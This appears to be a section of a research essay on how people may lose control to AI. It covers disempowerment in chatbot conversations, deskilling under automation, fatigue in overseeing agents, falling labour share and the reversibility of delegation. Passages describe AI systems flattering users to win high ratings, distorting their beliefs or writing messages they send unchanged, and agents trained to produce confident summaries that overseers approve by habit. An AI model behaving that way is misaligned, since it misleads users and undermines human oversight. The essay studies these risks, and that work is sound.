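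An agent's official scope can look narrower than it is. Many Claude Code users had rules that let it run any Python program. Such a rule names a single tool, but a Python program can do almost anything on the computer, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to allowing every command. Similarly, a hospital's purchasing agent with a limit of $1,000 per order could buy $10,000 worth of gloves in ten orders. The hospital would measure the agent's scope more accurately by adding up the dollars it spent and the suppliers it changed without approval last month than by reading the policy.

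### When there is no error to catch

All of these tests assume that somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That works for an expired licence, but people also ask AI whether to leave a partner or how to answer a friend, and the right answer to those questions depends on what they value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs of lost control.

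They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone wants to protect a local forest from a building project. An AI could wrongly convince her that the land is worthless scrub. It could pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic growth ahead of the forest. Or it could write a public comment that misstates her position, and she could send it because she is short of time.

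The definition concerns what happens in a situation, not what the person is capable of. The woman in the example could have written her own comment. Losing a skill doesn't count unless it stops people from seeing the world accurately or acting on their values, so sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars are not disempowered if they have GPS. Deferring to someone isn't enough either. The definition is therefore narrower than a lasting fall in control over outcomes. But Sharma and colleagues think repeated instances compound, because people end up in circumstances that reflect the distortions instead of what they wanted.

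A transcript rarely shows what someone did after the conversation, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. An AI system rated each conversation for the three types. The most common type of severe potential, for distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user, which can make harm more likely, appeared in about one in 300 conversations.

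Even at a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a week would have 100,000 severe cases a week. Some of the patterns clearly differed from ordinary advice. In one, users asked repeatedly, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, what to write to a romantic partner. They received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and seemed to send them almost unchanged. Some people who had sent messages like these later regretted it and said the words weren't theirs.

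Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The trend comes from a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, so it could reflect a change in who gave ratings or in how much people trusted AI. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to them. Repeated random samples of all conversations would be much better evidence.

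Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Perhaps they preferred an AI that agreed with them or made the decision for them, and would regret it later. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a lasting wish to defer, in which case the ratings were sincere and regret would be rare. Either way, satisfaction scores would be a poor warning of lost control, because they could rise as people gave up more of their judgement. A company that trained its AI to earn high ratings might encourage this. It would be more informative to ask people a month later whether they would make the same decision again, and whose decision they think it was.

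## Whether people keep the skill to do and check the work

Checking an agent's work takes skill as well as attention, and people may lose the skill once the agent does the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. People then lose the everyday practice that prepared them for these rare, hard cases.

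Bainbridge gives the example of a plant operator who has to move a process to a new setting. An experienced operator does this smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for a long time may perform like a beginner. When she has to take over, the process is probably behaving oddly, so she needs more skill than usual.

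An operator's knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would not have those skills. Anyone who takes over also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

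Asking people only to monitor doesn't avoid the problem. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display where little happens for only about half an hour before her attention slips. If the computer also makes better decisions than she does, she can't check each one, only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice. If the hospital's purchasing agent failed badly once a year, the hospital's buyers would practice handling such a failure only once a year.

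### Fading skills and skills never learned

People can lose skills they once practised, newcomers may never acquire them, and experts may become unable to judge work that they could not have produced. At the hospital, a buyer who chose suppliers for ten years may lose some of that skill, and one who joined after the hospital began using the agent may never have chosen a supplier. Both may have to approve a plan comparing 5,000 suppliers that neither could have drawn up.

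Fading is the easiest of these to detect. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that it appears as a drop from an earlier test result. A newcomer who never learned the skill has no earlier result, so the hospital would have to compare her with how buyers who joined before the agent was introduced performed at the same point in their careers.

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. Generative AI was helping to define jobs, write interview scoring guides and summarise what candidates said, although the recruiters maintained that they had the final say. The study concludes that recruiters risk losing both their expertise and their ability to decide when to use AI, and that the trend was particularly severe among juniors, though a few recruiters gained skills. The participants had between 1 and 27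 years of experience, which could change how the same tool affects them. A recruiter who has written scoring guides for decades can get out of practice, while one who is a year into the job may never have written one alone.

The interviews can't show how much skill anyone lost, because nobody tested it. Surati and colleagues also worded their question to make deskilling easier to admit, which may have encouraged some people to report it. Other professionals may report too little. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that people may not know how far their skills have decayed, and that they often play down the loss.

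### Pilots and doctors

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 of them fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Both studies can be right if hand flying becomes less precise with disuse but usually stays good enough.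 The result on thinking is more relevant to the hospital, since a buyer's work is mostly keeping track of a situation and noticing what is wrong.

Skills may fade at very different speeds. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a modelling paper, estimates rates of forgetting that differ by a factor of about 25, with pilots' motor skills among the slow and newly learned exam material among the fast. The estimates are rough because the paper fitted each rate to one reported decline, but they suggest that a single testing schedule won't suit every skill.

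The most discussed medical evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and the clinics used it on some days but not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

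Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

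*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists a further objection, that two other measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weak for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is proportionally similar to the drop in the main result. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a large fall.

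The results of examinations with AI are harder to explain as deskilling. In the later months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before the software arrived. Randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so a change in the patients or the pace of work seems likely to explain part of the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors who worked without it in those trials may have been deskilled too. In a published reply to critics, they described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

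A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent of examinations in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first. The trial could have missed a fall of up to about 5 percentage points among the experienced doctors.

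Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. As Pedersen and colleagues suggest, a loss of skill may disappear after people go back to working alone. An organisation that wants to know what its staff could do if the AI failed tomorrow should therefore test them before they have spent time working without it.

There is also some evidence of gains in skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

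van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the published letters, interpret the Polish result as "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. This could be good for patients as long as the software works. The letter argues that it becomes unsafe when institutions don't preserve the skills people need when the software is missing or wrong.

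### Learning with AI help

Experiments that assign AI help at random give clearer evidence, although most test how people learn a new skill rather than whether they keep an old one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz afterward, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group finished the tasks slightly faster, but that difference could have been chance. According to Anthropic, the gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill people need to find mistakes in an AI's code.

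Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What the programmer mostly did | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then made sure to understand it | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write everything | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began alone, then relied on AI more and more | 35% | 22 |
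| Had AI find and fix the errors | 24% | 31 |

The 26 people were spread over six patterns, so each average is based on about four people. The participants also chose their own approach, and someone who asks follow-up questions might have learned more anyway. But the programmers who scored 86 percent and those who scored 39 percent both had AI write their code, so a log of who wrote the code would not have distinguished the two groups.

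Trials that randomised the kind of AI help people received suggest that it affects their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about a thousand high-school students. A plain chatbot raised their scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version designed to tutor them with hints largely avoided this harm. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while AI only evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

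Even brief help from AI can affect how well people work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with fractions. In the larger one, some participants had an AI assistant for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for participants who never had AI. Those who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants took the test minutes after losing the assistant and earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some of the gap may reflect irritation or lower effort. In the paper's first experiment, the AI group also skipped more problems.

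Across studies, the average loss of skill is close to zero. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies of programming students. On final tests that barred AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower, which is indistinguishable from no difference. On tests that allowed AI, they scored 0.76 higher. The second result measures what a student and an AI can do together, and a school that looked only at that result could mistake it for learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI also overstated how well they later did alone. The hospital would make the same mistake if it judged its buyers' skill by the quality of the orders they place with the agent.

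These experiments mostly had people use chatbots for minutes or weeks, so they don't show what happens to an experienced buyer who supervises an agent for two years.

### Judging work that one could not produce

People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. For example, a buyer can check a supplier's licence without knowing how an AI agent found the supplier. Noticing that the agent never considered a better supplier is harder, because it takes much of the knowledge needed to do the search.

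Few studies have tested whether using AI weakens this kind of judgement. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which people spent several weeks checking whether claims were true. They did better with AI, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using AI declined. In another study it describes, AI helped people while they were using it but led to no later loss or gain.

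Researchers in theoretical computer science now have a severe form of this problem. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in the field, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they must submit a video of an author explaining the paper, which tests whether that author understands it.

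This is sensible to test, since an author who can explain a proof has a better chance of finding a flaw in it. But an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and reviewers can't question a recording. A stricter test would be to ask the author live what would go wrong if one assumption failed. That would take much more of the reviewers' time, though, and the conference's public list already had 1,665 submissions in November 2026.

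Programming contests that ban AI can instead test whether people can still write code themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces. Those whose records showed stronger signs of AI-style practice improved more slowly, except among people linked to the teams for two major competitions. The paper suggests that contests without AI select people who use AI to add to their practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement. But the study can't rule out that the most talented programmers keep improving however they practise.

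### How to measure retained skill

The easiest indicator to collect is a record of practice. The hospital could count the orders each buyer handled last month from start to finish without the agent. This count falls before the skill does, so it gives an early warning. It doesn't measure how much skill is left, and a buyer could raise it by choosing easy orders.

Periodic trials without AI measure the skill directly. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work without AI and keeping separate performance figures for work with and without it. The risk to patients depends on how much the AI helps. If it raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 100. If the doctors are like the experienced Norwegians, who did no better with AI, the trial may not harm patients at all.

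Trials on live cases also need large samples. Detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent with 80 percent reliability takes about 820 examinations in each period, and the Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before AI. It would be more practical to give every doctor the same recorded examinations, for which experts already know the right answers. The hospital could also test buyers on old orders, once it knows how the suppliers performed.

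Testing people without AI help shows what they could do if they had to, but not who gained the influence they lost. The test is unusually hard to game in a harmful way, because a buyer who practises for it keeps up her skill. The hospital would still have to randomly choose whom to test, or managers would send their best people.

In a timed takeover, the hospital stops the agent without warning and records how long staff need to place the next urgent orders correctly. This also tests whether they know which deliveries are late and which drugs are running low. The operators Bainbridge described needed up to half an hour to understand the current situation, even when they were in practice. The hospital should keep the agent ready to resume if a patient might go without a drug. A simulation would be safer, but a realistic one costs more to build, and staff would know that nothing was at stake.

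In blind error detection, people check a set of finished orders, some of them faulty, and try to find the faults without AI. Unlike people checking live work with planted errors, they know they are looking for mistakes, so the test measures their ability at full attention. Using both tests can show why someone checks poorly. A buyer who finds 80 percent of the errors in the exercise but 16 percent in live work needs more time or better incentives, while one who finds 16 percent in both needs training. The hospital has to pay experts to write convincing faults and keep replacing them as staff learn the old ones. But the exercise would avoid a danger Bainbridge noticed in live tests, that people stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

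Organisations have reasons to avoid all of these tests. If ten buyers each spend half a day a month working without the agent, the hospital loses about a quarter of a full-time job, and it probably bought the agent to save staff time. A failed takeover also creates a written record that a regulator or a patient's lawyer might use. Staff may fear that managers will use low scores to decide whom to dismiss. Testing staff in groups and using the results only to plan training would reduce that fear but hide which individuals need help.

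### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging a fast stream of plans, actions and explanations, so she gets tired and begins to approve by habit. Because she no longer does the underlying work, she also loses the knowledge she needs to find mistakes. Developers may then treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the agent to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make her checking even worse.

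Mitchell and colleagues blame the way developers and employers build and use agents, and they propose changes to both. An interface could ask a buyer to record her own choice before showing the agent's. An employer could rotate staff, schedule unaided work, plant known errors and stop rewarding people for the number of approvals they give. They acknowledge that monitoring how people check agents' work is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

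They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to assume that people will adapt, but it doesn't show that they won't. They also consider the objection that better-aligned AI will need less oversight. They reply that safety rules require human oversight now, and that training on people's preferences can't be relied on if those people have stopped checking carefully. This reply is convincing for systems that still depend on human approval, but weaker where an automated check catches more errors than people do, as Anthropic found with dangerous commands in Claude Code.

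The evidence supports some steps of the argument better than others. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after many approval prompts, which fits the claim about fatigue. But fatigue can pass after a night's sleep, so this result doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. The experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues show that people can learn less or perform worse after getting AI help, but the participants were not overseeing agents. The colonoscopy studies examined experienced professionals in their own jobs, but their findings conflict. The last step is that training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but do not measure it.

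The claim that design matters has the strongest support, since the tutor that gave hints avoided most of the harm that the plain chatbot caused. So overseeing an agent may not always erode the overseer's skill. A buyer who investigates the agent's orders and learns how each one turned out might even get better at her job.

A group of hospitals could test whether buyers lose skill when they only supervise an agent, and whether working without it for half a day a month is enough to prevent the loss. The group could choose at random which buyers get this practice, and give every buyer the same blind error test before the agent arrives and again a year later. If only the buyers without practice did worse on the second test, that would be good evidence of both effects.

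## Whether economies and states still need human work

The hospital's buyers could all stay skilled, check every order and choose their own suppliers, and still lose influence as a group. Suppose the hospital buys a purchasing agent but keeps it switched off as a backup, while its ten buyers still place all 300 daily orders. Without the agent, managers could place perhaps 60 orders a day during a walkout, so the walkout would stop 80 percent of orders. With the agent ready, they could place 285, and the walkout would stop only 5 percent.

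The buyers have delegated no work to AI, so a log of their AI use would be empty, and a survey of how much discretion they have in their work would show no change. But the hospital now has much less reason to listen when they ask for higher pay or object to a new policy.

### Influence through being needed

People have indirect control over an employer or a government when it would suffer from losing their cooperation. Workers can bargain, strike or quit, and a government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its taxpayers productive and willing to pay. This influence often works even when no one acts on it, since an employer may raise pay just because workers could quit.

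Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Businesses also need customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and most consumers get their money from work.

An employer can usually replace any single worker, so most of this influence belongs to workers as a group. The hospital still needs buyers if it replaces one with another, but it needs fewer if it replaces one with an agent.

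Pensioners can't strike and pay little tax on wages, yet political parties court them because they vote. Direct control, such as voting, can therefore protect people whose work nobody needs. But pensioners vote in states that still depend on working citizens, and nobody has seen how well voting protects people in a state that depends on hardly anyone.

### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) describes it as an indicator of whether labour or capital has the advantage. US employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below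 half since records began in 1929. Workers aren't necessarily earning less, because the share also falls when profits grow faster than pay.

A narrower measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers only nonfarm businesses, fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since 1947. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that it had stayed roughly between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century.

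Economists have a clear reason to expect AI agents to lower the labour share. Suppose a company spends 60 percent of its budget on staff and 40 percent on software, and the price of software halves relative to wages. If it then uses twice as much software per worker, it still spends 60 percent on staff. But if software can easily do the staff's work, the company might use four times as much per worker and spend only 43 percent of its budget on staff.

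In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken calls a falling labour share the surefire marker of AI agents' adoption. He finds no such fall since the release of ChatGPT, because he leaves out customs duties and other indirect taxes, which go to neither workers nor owners. For example, if workers' income fell from $55 to $54 of every $100 of output while indirect taxes rose from $8 to $10, the official labour share would fall by one point, but workers' share of the output left after those taxes would rise from 59.8 to 60 percent.

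Prakken's correction is reasonable, but his data end in the first quarter of 2026, and the official share fell by almost another point in the second, from 53.7 percent. One quarter is weak evidence of a new trend, and most of the long decline came before generative AI. By Prakken's measure, the share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of manufacturing abroad among the causes. The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed by Roytburg (2026) in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. The record low is therefore poor evidence that AI has made people less necessary.

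Another problem is that the labour share counts what workers are paid, which can be very different from what an economy would lose without them. The engineers who keep a city's power on earn a tiny fraction of its income, but most of the city would stop if they all left. Conversely, very high salaries for a few executives and AI researchers could keep the labour share up while most other workers became easy to replace.

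A fall in the labour share doesn't distinguish a transfer of income to AI from a transfer between people. The share workers lose goes mostly to the owners of capital, who are also people. Measuring AI's share of GDP separately, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, would help. But an agent's earnings legally belong to a company, so statisticians would have to decide how much of the company's profit to credit to the agent.

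### Jobs and pay in exposed occupations

An occupation is exposed to AI if AI could do, or greatly speed up, many of its tasks. Studies of employment and pay in exposed occupations can detect changes that would not show up in a national total.

One of the most detailed studies comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. Many workers had used chatbots, including 93 percent of those whose employers encouraged use and provided both a chatbot and training. Yet the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the study rules out effects larger than 2 percent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots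 also hired and dismissed people at the same rates as others.

Work did change in ways that pay records don't show. In workplaces with active AI initiatives, about 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output. When chatbots saved users time, most spent it on other parts of their jobs. Employers apparently still had plenty of work for them, at least through December 2024, when the pay data ended and AI agents were not yet common.

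But the Danish comparison could miss a loss of bargaining power. An accountant who refuses to use AI is as easy to replace with it as one who uses it. If AI weakened every accountant's position equally, users and non-users would still earn the same as each other.

Comparing whole occupations avoids this problem. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, compares 321 US occupations. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no detectable effect on employment. This pattern would appear if workers were losing bargaining power but keeping their jobs. But the drop was largest among low-paid service workers, and top earners showed no significant change. Since well-paid workers use AI more, part of the drop may have another cause, such as the end of the unusually large pay rises that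 low-paid workers got after the pandemic.

The clearest change in employment is among the young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Fortune (2026) reports that overall employment in the most exposed occupations fell by only 0.2 percent in the year to April, but by 3.8 percent among the youngest workers.

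Whether AI caused the gap is still unclear. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. Employers might have cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, or for reasons unrelated to AI. In the US the gap has kept widening since the Danish data ended, so the cause may have changed.

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment at firms using AI intensively was no different from that at other firms. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026. These results can fit with the payroll figures, because a graduate who can't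 find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and so not count as unemployed.

Hiring fewer junior workers may even help experienced ones for a while. If the hospital stops training new buyers, its current buyers become harder to replace with other people. They would lose that advantage once the agent could do their work too.

Older technology had a clearer link to job cuts. Henseke and colleagues found that this link had almost disappeared in Britain by 2024. Between 2017 and 2024, the share of workers who reported new technology in the past five years rose from 60 to 65 percent, while reports of job cuts fell from 33 to 29 percent. The researchers suggest that skills shortages and other pressures may have led employers to use technology to support their staff. The survey asked about any new computerised equipment or software, and the interviews ended in mid-2024, so the result is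 weak evidence about AI agents.

Workers could lose influence before any of these statistics move, because they expect to be replaced. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Job postings and layoffs in exposed occupations have shown no statistically significant response so far. But someone who believes an agent could replace her may not ask for a raise, even if she is wrong. This fear is therefore worth tracking, ideally in surveys that also ask whether workers have recently requested anything from their employers.

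### Tax revenue and the resource states

For governments, the closest equivalent to the labour share is the share of revenue that depends on people's work. This includes taxes on wages and, less directly, on what people buy with them. Roytburg points out that if more income goes to the owners of data centres, the economy could grow much faster than the tax base, which policymakers usually expect to grow in a boom.

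The share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages changes whenever tax policy does. Raising customs duties lowers it, although the government needs its workers as much as before. A more informative measure would be how much revenue the government would lose if people's earnings fell by a tenth. If 60 percent of revenue comes from taxes on wages and 20 percent from taxes on workers' spending, the loss is about 8 percent. If growing tax revenue from AI companies reduced those figures to 20 and 10 percent, the loss would be only about 3 percent. The government would also depend more on the companies' owners, so some of the citizens' influence would have passed to those owners.

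The best available evidence on whether this matters comes from states that depend on oil revenue. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he controlled for factors such as income. He suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduces public demand for a say in government, and that they can also pay for repression. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as the opposite case, where autocratic governments invested in education and the countries later became democracies.

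The main dispute is over whether oil causes the lack of democracy. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries and so end up dependent on oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as their resource income grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries, largely in the 1970s. In their analysis, the harmful effect appears after those takeovers.

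If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money. Oil revenue often goes directly to the state, whereas most AI profits go to private companies, and a government gets only what it can tax. There is also stronger evidence that oil helps autocracies survive than that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The oil states therefore give some reason to worry about governments that already ignore their citizens, but much less reason to expect a secure democracy to start ignoring its citizens.

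The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger. Oil revenue replaces citizens' taxes, but an oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and officials, and AI could eventually reduce the need for all of them.

### What stops when people stop working

The most direct measure of how much an employer needs people is the output it would lose if they withdrew:

Dependence on workers = 1 − (output without them ÷ normal output)

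For the hospital's buyers, this figure fell from 0.80 to 0.05 when the hospital began using the agent. The result depends on how long the withdrawal lasts. An agent might place nearly every order on the first day of a strike, but after a month there could be hundreds of disputed deliveries that only the buyers know how to settle. Separate figures for a day, a week and a month would be more useful.

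Official strike statistics usually count strikes and the working days lost to them, but they don't show how much output stopped. A low count is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because workers may be content or may know that a strike would achieve nothing. Labour agencies could ask employers how much of their normal output they kept up during each strike, and whether AI or other people, such as managers and temporary staff, did the strikers' work.

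Strikes are too rare to show whether most occupations are still needed, and they happen mainly where workers still have some power. A hospital could instead run purchasing for one day without its human buyers and for another day with the buyers but without the AI agent. If orders stop only when the buyers are absent, the buyers have a strong position. If orders stop only when the agent is off, the hospital depends on the agent and perhaps on the company that sells it.

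Such a test could harm the people it is meant to protect, since a hospital that proved it could manage without its buyers would be in a stronger position in the next pay negotiation. Employers who only had to answer a survey might also exaggerate how well they could cope, to discourage strikes. An independent agency could reduce both problems by collecting the figures confidentially and publishing them only for whole occupations.

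### How early income and employment figures move

Income figures probably change too late to be relied on. The buyers lost their bargaining power when the hospital installed the agent, but their pay may not change until the next contract. Humlum and Vestergaard likewise found that employers reorganised work well before any effect appeared in earnings or hours.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. This can happen because the tasks that still need people limit total output, so employers pay more for them as the rest get cheaper. When AI can do those tasks too, workers quickly lose this advantage, so wages would be highest shortly before they collapse.

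However, governments already collect these figures frequently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its second-quarter labour share in early August, about five weeks after the quarter ended, while gaps between British surveys of task discretion have been as long as seven years. A single company can do little to change a national figure and has no reason to try.

A steady labour share is weak reassurance, but it would be strong evidence that economies needed people less if the share fell rapidly in several countries at once and tariffs and ordinary business cycles could not explain the fall. Payroll data on new hires should change sooner than the labour share, because an employer can stop recruiting years before it dismisses anyone. Statistical agencies could publish monthly figures on hiring and starting pay, by age, for occupations exposed to AI. A fall in both would suggest that employers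 needed fewer new people, but if hiring fell while pay rose, employers might only be having trouble finding enough of them.

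## When lost control cannot be recovered

Reversibility is the practical ability to return a delegated task or decision to people. An organisation can lose this ability while it still has the legal right to take the task back. For example, an employer that has stopped hiring can advertise for new staff immediately, but it may wait years before the recruits can do the work.

### Degrees of irreversibility

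A loss of control can be expensive to undo, impossible to undo in time, or impossible to undo at all. Suppose the hospital wants its buyers to choose suppliers again, which would take three months of retraining. In an ordinary year, that is only expensive. If the agent fails when the hospital has two weeks' supply of insulin, three months is too long. The loss would be impossible to undo at all only if no amount of time or money could restore the buyers' ability to choose.

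For most processes, the hospital has to compare how long recovery would take with how long it can wait. Either can get worse without anyone noticing. If the hospital saves money by cutting its insulin stock from two weeks to three days, the delegation becomes harder to reverse, even though the buyers are as skilled as before.

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) describes a similar scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity and preclusion to irreversibility. A decision's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke, and whether a substitute exists. The same decision can also be easier to reverse for some parties than for others. The hospital might rebuild its purchasing department in two years, while a buyer who lost her job at 60 might never work as a buyer again.

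Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failure to recover control by some date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. An auditor who finds that the hospital hasn't regained control after two years should report only that, since recovery may just be slow. To call the loss irreversible, the auditor would have to explain what blocks every realistic way to regain control.

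### Three barriers to taking control back

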